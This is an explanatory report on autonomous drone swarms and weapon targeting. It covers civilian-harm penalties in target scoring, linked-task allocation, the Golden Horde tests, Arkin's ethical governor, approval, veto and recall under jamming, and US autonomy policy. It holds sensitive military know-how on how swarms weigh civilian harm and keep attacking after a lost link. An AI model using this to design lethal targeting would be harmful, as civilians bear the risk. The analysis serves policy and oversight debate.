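Raising the penalty from 60 to 80 only moves X further down the list, so a drone with no better target still attacks it. Even a penalty of 120 stops protecting X if someone raises its value enough.

Both kinds of rule can go into one formula. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if drone $i$ goes to target $j$ and 0 otherwise, $v_j$ the target's value and $h_j$ the expected civilian harm. The planner then solves

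$$\max \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,(v_j - \lambda h_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{ij} = 0 \text{ whenever } h_j > H .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of points subtracted for each unit of expected harm, and $H$ is the most harm the rules allow for any one target. If X's penalty of 60 stands for three expected casualties at 20 points each, the designer has decided that a target worth 100 justifies up to five expected casualties. The other drones receive only the bid of 40, which is the same as a bid on a target worth 40 with nobody nearby.

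Prohibitions have their own weaknesses. A rule against attacks within 500 m of a hospital treats a target at 510 m like one at 5 km, and it doesn't protect a hospital missing from the map. A designer can make the cutoff less abrupt by adding a penalty for targets between 500 m and 1 km away. Prohibitions can also rule out every option, so someone has to decide in advance what a drone does then.

### Tasks that depend on each other

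The rule "attack only if another drone confirms the target" links two tasks, but ordinary bundle bidding scores tasks one at a time. Bundle bidding also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that taking one task never makes another more valuable. The confirmation rule violates this assumption because the attack has no value until another drone takes on the confirmation task.

Choi, Whitten and How extended the bundle algorithm to handle such rules in *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* (2010). If the rules only prefer cooperation, their method applies a penalty to the scores. If the rules require it, the drones eliminate tasks that would break the requirement.

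Whitten, Choi and colleagues cover many more kinds of rule in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*. One task may depend on another, two may depend on each other, or two may exclude each other. Tasks may also have to start together or in a set order. For example, if tracking a vehicle is worth 100 with two drones and 30 with one, the designer lists two tasks worth 50 each that depend on each other, and a solo task worth 30 that excludes both.

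How a drone bids depends on the type of dependency between tasks. If a photograph of the target is useful even without an attack, some drone will claim the task of taking it. Drones can then use pessimistic bidding for the attack, in which a drone may bid only when its records show that other drones have claimed every task the attack depends on. If the photographing drone later gives up its task, the attacking drone must release the attack and every task it added to its bundle afterwards.

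If neither task is worth anything alone, pessimistic bidding leaves each drone waiting for the other to go first. Optimistic bidding lets a drone claim one task and wait a set number of rounds for another drone to claim the other. If none does, the drone releases its task and uses up one of its limited attempts. With no attempts left, it can bid on that task only when other drones have already claimed the tasks that task depends on.

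If A has two attempts and loses contact with the swarm, it claims the attack, waits, releases it, tries once more and stops. Stopping is the right result for an attack that needs confirmation. But drone B may meanwhile have used up its attempts at the confirmation task. When the link returns, both drones are free but neither is allowed to bid first, so both tasks stay unassigned. Designers could avoid this by restoring the attempts whenever a drone regains contact.

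Whitten and colleagues simulated 16 drones on a search, track and strike mission. Only three could strike, and each strike needed a second drone to measure the target's position, with the two arriving within 20 seconds of each other. A strike scored up to 100, a later damage check 50 and a simple observation 10. Results were averaged over 80 random trials per setting. The ordinary bundle algorithm assigned about as many tasks as the extended one, but many of its tasks couldn't go ahead because a partner was missing. The ordinary algorithm's score levelled off beyond about ten groups of linked tasks, while the extended version's kept rising up to 30, the most tested. The extended version sent more messages as tasks were added, whereas the ordinary algorithm's traffic stayed roughly constant. The simulation didn't vary the quality of the radio links.

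These rules cover assignment and timing, but not what the second drone finds. If B claims the confirmation task and sees a bus, the assignment still satisfies the rule. The attacking drone's software therefore needs a separate check that a positive confirmation has arrived. Each drone also checks the rule against its own records, so if B drops out and the message saying so is lost, A's records will still show that it has a partner.

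Making two tasks mutually exclusive also leaves part of the decision to the scores, because a drone must outbid the winners of both tasks to claim either one. For example, observing a vehicle may exclude striking it, but if observing scores 10 and striking scores 100, the strike will usually win whenever drones that can carry it out are available.

### Preloaded rules in Golden Horde

The US Air Force has flown weapons that choose targets within preloaded limits. Golden Horde, a programme of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), fitted small gliding bombs with radios and software for dividing targets. Before each flight, a mission planner loaded rules of engagement, which AFRL (2021) describes as a set of constraints, and a list of approved "plays". These are prepared manoeuvres like those that CODE's aircraft seem to have followed, and the weapons switch each one on or off under set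 conditions. The defence publisher Janes reports that the system can select only from these plays and cannot violate the rules of engagement. The weapons could still break the intended rules if the planner encoded them wrongly or the sensors misidentified a target.

In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which began communicating with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The rules gave two other targets the highest priority, so the bombs selected those. But a faulty software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, so, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the bombs defaulted to a fail-safe location and hit that.

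A drone that runs out of permitted options can circle or fly home, but a falling bomb needs a safe place to land. That is easy to find on a test range, but in a war someone would have to choose the place before launch, and it would have to stay clear of people until impact. Neither bomb in the test hit the target it had chosen, but the principal investigator was "very pleased" because the networking and target selection had worked.

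AFRL fixed the fault and reports that on 19 February 2021 four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. In the third test, on 25 May, two aircraft released six bombs, and a ground station ordered them in flight to attack a new high-priority target, which AFRL calls an in-flight target update. Such an update needs a working link. If it had reached only four of the six bombs, the other two would have continued with the old priorities, but AFRL doesn't report a test of that case. AFRL said after the first test that there was no intention to add the technology to this bomb, and the programme later moved on to simulation.

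### Operators who change the weights during a mission

People can also adjust the score function while the drones are flying. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this at MIT and reported the results in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Their 30 participants were mostly students, and only one had served in the military. Each supervised four simulated vehicles that divided tasks with the bundle algorithm. The participants identified targets and had to approve every weapon launch.

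The planner scored five goals: covering the area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. Ten participants couldn't change the weights, ten could choose one goal at a time as the priority, and ten could choose any combination. A chosen goal had a weight of 1 and an unchosen one 0.05, so the planner still pursued unchosen goals a little. But the weight for destroying hostile targets fell to 0 when the operator didn't choose that goal, so that the planner wouldn't plan attacks without permission.

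Each participant flew a 20-minute mission with fixed rules of engagement and another in which the rules changed every five minutes. The three groups didn't differ significantly in area searched, targets found, tracking or hostile targets destroyed. Participants who could combine goals understood the situation better on some measures and were more confident in their performance. The single-choice group found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the top priority.

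But three operators in the single-choice group also destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it. Nobody in the other groups did. The planner sent the armed drone to destroy targets only if the operator had selected that goal, and the operator then had to approve the launch. Each of the three therefore seems to have made the same mistake twice, so approval by the person who had set the wrong priority was a weak safeguard. Clare and colleagues suggest that the interface made errors more likely because it needed constant adjustment. Single-choice operators changed the weights an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for operators who could combine goals. But the evidence for blaming the interface is thin, because even if it made no difference, all three rule-breakers would fall into the same group about 9% of the time.

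Clare and colleagues also recount an earlier experiment in which six people planned missions for several drones. An interface that didn't let operators change the weights produced the best plans on the two measures the instructions stressed, target value and mission time. Afterwards, participants said they had also considered things like risk. The formula left out part of what they wanted, so a lower score didn't necessarily mean a worse plan. A participant in the 30-person study complained of having to "trick" the planner into doing things.

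*Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) reports outdoor flights with a scheduling system that people and software operate together. The flights exposed the system to vehicle failures and an uncertain environment.

### When two groups have different orders

Vehicles in the MIT system can continue their plans if the ground link fails, but they can't receive new weights. At a rate of 28 changes in 20 minutes, a vehicle out of contact for five minutes would miss about seven. If the swarm has split and only one part can receive the operator's updates, the two parts will work from different versions of the orders.

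The bundle algorithm doesn't resolve differences in orders when drones meet again, because the drones agree only on who has won each task, not on the information behind the bids. Suppose drone A has old orders that give site X a value of 100, and it bids 80. Drone B has newer orders that cancel X, so it doesn't bid. When they compare lists, A's 80 is the only bid, so B records A as the winner of a task their commander has cancelled. If the new orders had also rescaled all the values from a range of 0–100 to 0–10, drones with the old orders would win nearly every task.

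A designer can prevent this by numbering each version of the orders and attaching the number to every bid. When two drones meet, the drone with the older version adopts the newer one, discards its bids and bids again. The orders need the operator's signature, since otherwise a captured drone could spread false orders under a higher number. Numbering also fails if two commanders each issue a "version 8" to different halves of the swarm, unless the software has a rule for whose orders take precedence.

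Prohibitions are easier to combine than target values. If drones have two versions of their orders and can't tell which is current, they can obey every prohibition in both. They may then leave alone a target that the commander has just permitted, but they won't attack one that either version forbids. No similar rule works for values, because averaging 100 and 10 gives a priority that neither version contains.

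Limits on the swarm's total number of attacks are harder to enforce. Suppose the rules allow four attacks in a district before a person reviews the results. If the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate, each may make four attacks, for a total of eight. The planner could instead assign four permits to particular drones before launch. The limit then holds however the network breaks up, but a permit goes unused if its drone is in the wrong place.

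None of these rules can get new information to a group that is still cut off. But an order can have an expiry time, after which the drones fall back on stricter limits, so the old permissions don't last indefinitely.

### The dispute over scoring legal judgments

Some rules of engagement, such as a boundary or a time, are easy to write as limits. The law of war also requires distinction, which means telling military targets from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Researchers disagree over whether software can score either one.

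The best-known attempt is the ethical governor of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It first checks a list of prohibitions written in logical form, such as one against attacking near a cultural landmark. If none applies, it blocks the attack unless a rule of engagement requires it. It then searches for the weapon and release point that should do the least harm to civilians while destroying the target. Finally, it checks the expected harm against a table of limits based on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The table allows low harm to civilians for a target rated 2, medium harm for 3 or 4, and high harm for 5. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

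The first steps are prohibitions that apply however valuable the target is. The last step uses a coarse scale to set how much civilian harm is allowed for each target rating. Raising a target's rating from 4 to 5 permits a previously forbidden level of harm, so whoever rates the targets largely decides how many civilians an attack may endanger.

In one simulation, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. These runs show that the governor follows its rules, but they don't test whether it can recognise a funeral or a taxi, because Arkin's team assumed accurate target recognition.

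In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), Sharkey argues that robots can neither tell combatants from non-combatants nor ensure a proportionate response. Better sensors and recognition software could weaken the first objection, though the pickups in the Pentagon trial show that it still applies, and a person's status may depend on conduct that a camera doesn't capture. Better sensors don't answer the second, because someone still has to decide how much harm a given advantage justifies. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey calls for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots and argues that misunderstandings about the limits of artificial intelligence have obstructed one.

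*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* objects to comparing an ethical governor to the governor on a steam engine. Whoever runs a steam engine wants a steady speed, but a military operator may want an attack that the ethical governor would block. The article argues that the design leaves out conscience and dissent, so the governor has no equivalent of a soldier's ability to refuse an attack that breaks no written rule. It also warns that experimental controllers could settle ethical questions out of public view. Some critics reject the research itself because they think it makes autonomous weapons look acceptable.

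Arkin (2013), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, calls the proposed ban premature because machines, even if imperfect, may obey the law more consistently than soldiers do in the confusion of battle. If they would save civilians, he argues, there may even be a moral duty to develop them. Vaske's summary of the essay leaves open whether machines without human moral faculties can comply as well as soldiers. Elsewhere Arkin writes that a person is still in the loop at the highest level, because the robot may act only in support of a mission it has been given. That is much looser control than having a person approve each target.

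His comparison with soldiers is easier to test for distinction than for proportionality. Testers can show people and software the same vehicles and count the mistakes. Proportionality has no agreed set of right answers, so a test could at best measure how often the software agrees with experienced commanders or lawyers.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, gives more of this judgement to lawyers. It proposes scoring a weapon before use by simulating many variants of a mission such as the convoy attack. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means minimal compliance as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mark improvement on that baseline, and letters record ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. The paper gives no scores for any actual weapon. DARPA funded the work, and two of the four researchers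 are at the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The proposal still needs a scale for compliance, but a person sets its starting point and can examine the results before launch.

*Robots and Respect* argues that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, but that such targeting is still ethically problematic. In a restricted domain, such as open sea with no civilian ships nearby, a swarm might need only prohibitions and no score for civilian harm. The hard cases are those where some civilian harm is permissible and the software has to decide how much.

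Whether any armed force will use the governor is unclear. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback, though the Defense Department kept talking to him. Arkin's two simulations involved only one aircraft. In a swarm, two drones attacking neighbouring vehicles could each estimate low civilian harm and approve their own attacks, even though people between the vehicles would face both explosions. To check the combined harm, the drones would have to exchange estimates before either attacks, over links that may have failed.

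## Human approval, veto and loss of link

Scores and limits shape what a swarm does from launch. During the flight, a person can also approve an attack, forbid one or recall the drones. These decisions have to reach the drones by radio. They are also based on a particular assignment of targets, which the drones may change a minute later.

### What an approval covers

Suppose an operator studies a camera image of a vehicle and approves an attack on it by drone A, which is two minutes away, carries a small warhead and will approach over open fields. Then A loses a motor, and drone B wins the task in the next round of bidding. B is six minutes away, carries a larger warhead and will approach over a school.

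If the operator approved only an attack by drone A on a vehicle, the approval lapses when drone B takes over the target, and B needs a new one. If the operator approved an attack on the vehicle by any drone, the approval passes to B, and it then covers a weapon, a route and a time that the operator never considered.

Letting approvals lapse is safer, but it can overwhelm the operator. If each new approval takes ten seconds, the operator would need about three minutes for the median of 19 transfers in Liu and Zhang's CC-OPI missions, and 110 minutes for the 660 transfers when bundle bidding is rerun. The software could ask only when a drone is about to commit itself, but the operator would then have the least time to think.

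An approval can instead set conditions without naming a drone. For example, it might allow one warhead up to a certain size to be used against this vehicle before 10:20, with no approach over the school. The swarm can then reassign the task among drones that meet the conditions, but B would have to request a new approval. The number of weapons matters because A may be intact but out of contact, and both drones could then attack under one approval. Limiting the approval to one warhead doesn't prevent this by itself, since neither drone can signal to the other that it has used the approval.

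An operator might approve a list of twelve targets at 10:00 and leave eight drones to divide them. The operator has judged every target, but not the order of attack or which targets the swarm will drop if it runs short of drones. A drone that reaches the first of its five targets at 10:08, and another every eight minutes, reaches the last at 10:40. If it then takes over a sixth from a drone that crashed, it may get there at 10:48, 48 minutes after the operator last looked at that target. Each target on the list therefore needs its own deadline.

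The broadest approval covers an area, a period and a type of target, such as any tracked military vehicle inside a box until 11:00. The drones may attack vehicles that no person has seen. The approval still holds when targets are reassigned, because it never depended on a particular drone or vehicle. Whether the drones attack only approved targets depends on the software recognising the type correctly and keeping to the box. In the Pentagon trial, the software failed to do either with the white pickups, and a commander who was checking each proposal prevented the attack.

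| What the person does | If the drones reassign a task | If the link to the person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a drone and target as a pair | The approval lapses | The approved drone may attack, but no other can replace it |
| Approves a target | The approval passes to the new drone | Any drone in the group may attack on old information |
| Approves a list | The approvals pass on, and the order may change | The same, with the last targets the most out of date |
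| Authorizes an area, period and target type | The authorization still applies | The drones go on finding new targets until the period ends |
| Vetoes an attack | Another drone may propose the same target | The veto doesn't arrive |
| Recalls the swarm | Drones that missed the recall may take up the released tasks | The recall doesn't arrive |

### Silence as consent

Under a veto system, a drone announces an attack and carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time, perhaps 30 seconds. This saves the operator effort, but an attack goes ahead if either the announcement or the objection is lost. If each message has a 30% chance of getting lost, both arrive only 49% of the time, so about half the attacks that the operator would have stopped go ahead. Under an approval system, the same losses would instead block about half the attacks that the operator wanted.

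A designer can reduce this risk by letting silence count as consent only while the drone is receiving a regular signal from the operator's station. This covers a lost link, but the signal doesn't show that anyone is looking at the screen. A system that required proof of that would be close to requiring approval.

A veto also has to hold when another drone takes over the target. If an operator stops drone A from attacking a vehicle, the vehicle stays on the list with its full value and no drone assigned to it, so drone B may claim it and announce an attack. In a swarm of ten, the operator could have to refuse ten times. The veto should therefore apply to the target, and the drones should pass it to one another as a prohibition. Even this can fail if B's estimate of the vehicle's position is 40 m from A's and the software lists it as a new target.

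### Recalling a swarm

A recall has to reach every drone, which is much harder than reaching any one of them. Suppose an operator broadcasts a recall five times, and each copy has an independent 50% chance of failing to reach a given drone. The chance that all five copies miss that drone is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. But for a swarm of twenty, the chance that every drone hears at least one copy is

$$(1 - 0.5^5)^{20} \approx 0.53 .$$

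The operator needs eleven broadcasts for a 99% chance of reaching all twenty drones. If losses come in bursts, it is better to space the broadcasts out. The drones can also help by repeating what they hear. Suppose the operator broadcasts five times and a drone has three neighbours that heard the recall. If each neighbour repeats it once over a link that also fails half the time, the drone's chance of missing the recall falls from 3% to 0.4%. If every drone has three such neighbours, the chance of reaching all twenty rises to about 92%.

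Repeating a recall order doesn't help when a group is out of reach, because every copy will fail. Planned meetings can still get the order to the group, but it has to wait until those meetings take place.

If a recall reaches only part of a swarm, the remaining drones can take over the tasks of those that leave. Suppose nineteen drones turn for home and release their tasks, while the twentieth misses the message but can still exchange lists with the others as they pass. It sees that nobody has claimed the released targets and bids for them. The recall should therefore cancel the tasks as well as bring the drones home, and the returning drones should pass it on.

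There is also little time to cancel an attack once a drone is near its target. In Auterion's demonstration in Maryland, the quadcopters flew the last 200 m by themselves, which takes eight seconds at 25 m/s. Broadcasting an order five times, two seconds apart, takes just as long. A commander may have a legal duty to call off the attack, but if the first broadcast went out at the start of those 200 m, the last would arrive as the drone reached the target.

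### What the drones do when the operator falls silent

Designers have to decide before launch what a drone should do if it loses its link to its operator. There are four common choices.

| Behaviour | What happens to its tasks | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Other drones take them over, or nobody does | The attack stops |
| Hold in a safe place | They wait | A delay, until the battery runs low |
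| Continue with approved targets | The drone carries them out on old information | The operator can't cancel or add targets |
| Continue freely | The drone also chooses new targets | The operator loses all say, but the attack goes on |

Returning home is the easiest behaviour to defend legally, but also the easiest for an enemy to exploit, since one jammer could protect a whole district. It can also leave the drone's tasks undone if the drone can't tell the others that it has left. Holding position postpones the decision. A quadcopter that has 12 minutes of battery left and needs five to get home can wait for seven, after which its software needs another instruction.

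Continuing with approved targets seems a reasonable compromise when attacking fixed military equipment far from civilians. It is much less safe for vehicles, which may move or pick up passengers. If the swarm has split, two groups with the same list may also attack the same targets. Switching to pair approvals when the link fails would prevent this, provided the drones had already agreed on who held which targets, because each drone keeps its own targets and takes no others. It also means that no other drone takes over a crashed drone's targets.

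Under the fourth behaviour, losing the link increases what the software is allowed to decide. An enemy who jams such a swarm cuts off the only person who could correct its mistakes, which matters if decoys or civilians are nearby. No one could correct the V2Us that Ukraine recovered without modems once they had launched. Software could avoid the problem by narrowing the drones' permissions when the link is lost. Defence against missiles may be an exception, because waiting for a person could let every missile through.

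Designers also have to decide when a drone should treat missed messages as a lost link. With the bursty links described earlier, a drone that turned back after four missed messages would often do so while its operator's station was still transmitting.

### Permissions that expire

An operator can make the narrowing automatic by granting permissions that lapse unless renewed. Suppose a drone may attack for five minutes after the last renewal it received, and the operator's station sends a renewal every minute. If the operator stops the renewals to halt the swarm, every drone, including those out of reach, loses permission within five minutes. This is the only form of recall described here that works across a partition, because no message has to arrive.

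Drones can also lose permission when the operator wants them to continue. If each renewal has an independent 50% chance of getting lost, a drone has about a 62% chance of missing five in a row during an hour-long mission. Extending the permission to ten minutes cuts the chance of losing it to about 2.5%, but a drone that can't be reached may go on attacking for up to ten minutes after the operator changes their mind. Under continuous jamming, every drone stops attacking once its permission runs out, even if good targets remain.

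How long permission to fire should last depends on the task. Five minutes may be too long for an attack on vehicles near a town. But if drones defending a ship against missiles had the same limit, an enemy could disarm them by jamming for six minutes before firing, so a much longer permission might be safer.

If drone A has one minute left on its permission to attack a target and drone B takes over the task from three minutes away, the permission will expire before B arrives unless it is renewed. If the score function leaves out the expiry time, the swarm would keep assigning the task to drones that can't arrive while the permission is valid. Renewals also need signatures and their own expiry times, or an enemy could record one and replay it later.

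### What US policy requires

The Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the system did not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorized human operator had already selected them. A drone covered by this rule could therefore still attack approved targets after losing its link, but could not select new ones. The rule did not cover weapons that the Pentagon classed as autonomous.

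The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancelled the 2012 text on 25 January 2023 and contains no equivalent of that clause. It keeps a more general rule that weapons must complete their engagements within a time, area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A cut-off drone can't obtain input, so it must stop if it can't keep to those constraints. If it can, losing the link doesn't by itself require it to stop.

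The Pentagon directive's definitions keep part of the old rule. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though its software may prioritize those targets and decide when to fire. A swarm that reassigns targets within an operator's list could therefore still count as semi-autonomous. An operator who authorizes attacks on every tank of a certain model has not selected a specific group, because the directive excludes general types of target. A swarm acting on that authorization would be autonomous and would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

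The senior review isn't required for certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises and can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That supervision depends on a link, and the directive doesn't specify how the exception applies when jamming cuts the link. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intended use as well as capability. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that could operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine tells troops to use them that way. Doctrine may restrain an operator who has a link, but it doesn't restrain a drone that has lost its link unless the drone's software contains the same restriction.

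Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new text still lists degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the things that can make weapons fail. The text also drops the word "human" before "operator", but this matters less than the missing clause on lost links because the text defines an operator as a person.

The 2023 directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to rewrite the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if a revision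 shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee has proposed requiring operator supervision, a means to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that allow manual control. Manual control needs a working link, so such a law would still have to specify what a jammed swarm may do.

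### How many decisions one person can make

Bidding relieves people of steering the drones, but not of judging targets. A common estimate of how many robots one person can handle, known as fan-out, is

$$N = 1 + \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{attention}}} ,$$

where $T_{\text{alone}}$ is how long a robot can work unattended and $T_{\text{attention}}$ is how long the person then spends on it. If a drone works alone for four minutes and then needs 30 seconds, one person can handle nine. This is optimistic, because drones don't wait their turn. If three ask for help at once, the third waits a minute.

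An operator's workload depends more on the number of decisions than on the number of drones. If twenty drones each propose a target every ten minutes, the operator receives two proposals a minute. If a careful check takes 45 seconds, that is 90 seconds of work every minute, so the operator must either delay attacks or check less carefully. The five drones in Auterion's Maryland test needed only one approval. Readers therefore can't tell much about how well one person supervised a large swarm without knowing the number of targets and the time spent on each.

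A light workload doesn't guarantee careful approval either. The three operators who approved forbidden strikes in the MIT experiment were each supervising only four vehicles. Trained soldiers might do better than those participants, but they may also be tired or under fire.

Accurate software can make it harder for an operator to keep checking carefully. If 99% of proposals are correct and two arrive each minute, a wrong one appears only about every 50 minutes. A long record of approvals doesn't show whether the operator was judging the targets or simply accepting the software's proposals. Trainers could find out by inserting false proposals into exercises and counting how many the operator rejects. The commanders in the Pentagon trial were right to reject the pickups, but they were taking part in a test of whether the software could make that mistake.

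The US delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, finds a similar risk in drone swarms for disaster relief, where organisations reduce their duty of oversight to prompts on a screen and operators remain formally responsible without a practical chance to question what the system proposes. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine. Researchers call this position the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

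### Deciding the conditions beforehand

The American delegation concluded from the case of an operator who acts by reflex that a person's presence does not guarantee judgment, and that people can exercise judgment through automation. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a weapon, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the weapon will perform. They observe that US policy relies mainly on design and testing but returns to direct control when a weapon can't carry out its operator's intentions.

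An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that talk of a human "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons don't have, and that people exercise judgment when they authorize force before deployment. The article ties this to the prospect of fighting in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The comparison with older weapons is fair but limited. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell doesn't pass its target to another shell or stay in the air for half an hour looking for a new one.

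*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops this idea furthest, proposing advance control directives. Devitt models these on advance care directives, in which patients set out the treatment they want in case they later can't decide for themselves. Commanders would likewise set out their wishes in advance for periods when autonomous systems act too fast, too slowly or in too great a number for anyone to follow. The directive would be an explicit contract that investigators could compare with what the system did.

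The commander would have to prepare for this by working with the system through development, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow down decisions that take milliseconds and speed up missions that last for weeks, so that people could follow them. For swarms, Devitt suggests running many simulated missions at high speed and using the results to write guidance. For a jammed swarm, this guidance might specify how long to continue with approved targets, when to return and which attacks need a new confirmation. The main advantage of writing it before the mission is that people have time to consult lawyers and engineers and argue about hard cases.

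Devitt presents this as a method and doesn't set out the legal requirements or prohibitions that each directive would need. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough, which is a serious gap for swarms. With 20 drones, there are more than a million possible combinations of drones that can receive the operator's signal, even without counting the links between drones, the targets or the enemy's actions. Testers can simulate only a sample of these situations, and by Devitt's own account, a commander is not morally responsible for outcomes they couldn't have foreseen.

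The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not accept prior authorization as enough. As Devitt reports, it wants effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets. A swarm beyond radio contact can't meet the supervision requirement, even if its commander authorized the attack before launch. Permissions that expire would come closer, but they deactivate the swarm only after a delay and can't respond to a particular mistake.

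Control through design also requires institutions to test and monitor swarms so that commanders have grounds to trust them, and there is reason to doubt that this happens. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog for Congress, of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said that their requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300.

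The medical comparison also has a weakness, because patients who write an advance care directive accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent. When something unexpected happens in a hospital, doctors, relatives or an appointed representative can interpret the patient's wishes, but a drone that has lost its link has only its software.

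## Crewed aircraft directing uncrewed wingmen

A pilot flying near a drone can sometimes reach it when jamming has cut it off from the ground, because the signal has less distance to travel. This is part of the appeal of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), jet-powered uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes them as a way to extend a fighter's sensors and weapons and to take on risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. But the pilot also has to fly the fighter, and the link may carry little more than short messages.

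### What the pilot leaves to the wingman

Directing a wingman involves several layers of decisions, and they need very different amounts of a pilot's time.

| Layer | Example | How often it needs a decision | Usual division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Moving the control surfaces | Many times a second | Software |
| Formation | Staying 5 km to the left | Every few seconds | The pilot sets a position, and software keeps it |
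| Sensing | Searching a sector | Every few seconds | The pilot names the sector, and software points the sensors |
| Tactics | Patrolling an area | Every few minutes | The pilot gives a short order, and software plans the manoeuvres |
| Weapon assignment | Firing at a particular aircraft | Once per target | A person decides, and software carries out the launch |

In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed Anduril's YFQ-44A drone through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave high-level directives and software on the drone worked out how to follow them. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force hasn't disclosed the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software. A "high-level" directive could therefore be anything from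 "patrol here" to "turn towards that contact", and the first leaves the drone much more to decide than the second.

Weapon assignment differs from the other layers. The order to attack a contact can be a few words long, but the pilot may need a lot of information to judge whether to give it.

### Why the link is narrow

A radio that transmits in every direction can reveal the fighter's position. A directional link sends its energy in a narrow beam, so an enemy outside the beam has trouble detecting it. But the two antennas have to stay pointed at each other, and a banking aircraft can block the beam with its own wing.

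A beam 7 degrees wide is about 2.4 km across at a wingman 20 km away. If the wingman starts flying sideways from the center of the beam at 250 m/s just as a message is lost, it will be outside the beam within five seconds. The fighter then has to search for it with a wider or moving beam, which is easier to detect. Planning in advance where both aircraft will go after losing contact can reduce this risk.

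Designers can also keep the transmission weak, but a weaker signal carries less data. On a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, a 100-character order takes less than a tenth of a second to send. A compressed photograph of 200 kilobytes takes 160 seconds, during which the wingman flies 40 km.

A wingman can avoid that delay by sending a label, a position and a confidence score, but the pilot then relies on the drone's recognition software. Pilots who fire at aircraft beyond visual range already act on radar tracks, so relying on software changes less for them than for someone attacking vehicles near a village. The CCA programme began with air combat, but Anduril has since checked that the YFQ-44A can carry several weapons for ground targets, according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions* (D'Urso, 2026).

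### One task, three kinds of instruction

Suppose a pilot with two wingmen wants a closer look at an unknown aircraft, contact 7. Wingman 1 is 30 km from it with plenty of fuel. Wingman 2 is 15 km away but running low.

With a direct command, the pilot tells wingman 2 which course to fly and where to point its camera. The wingman obeys, and the pilot may find out about the fuel only when the wingman has to turn back. If contact 7 changes course, the pilot has to send a new command, so the link has to keep working.

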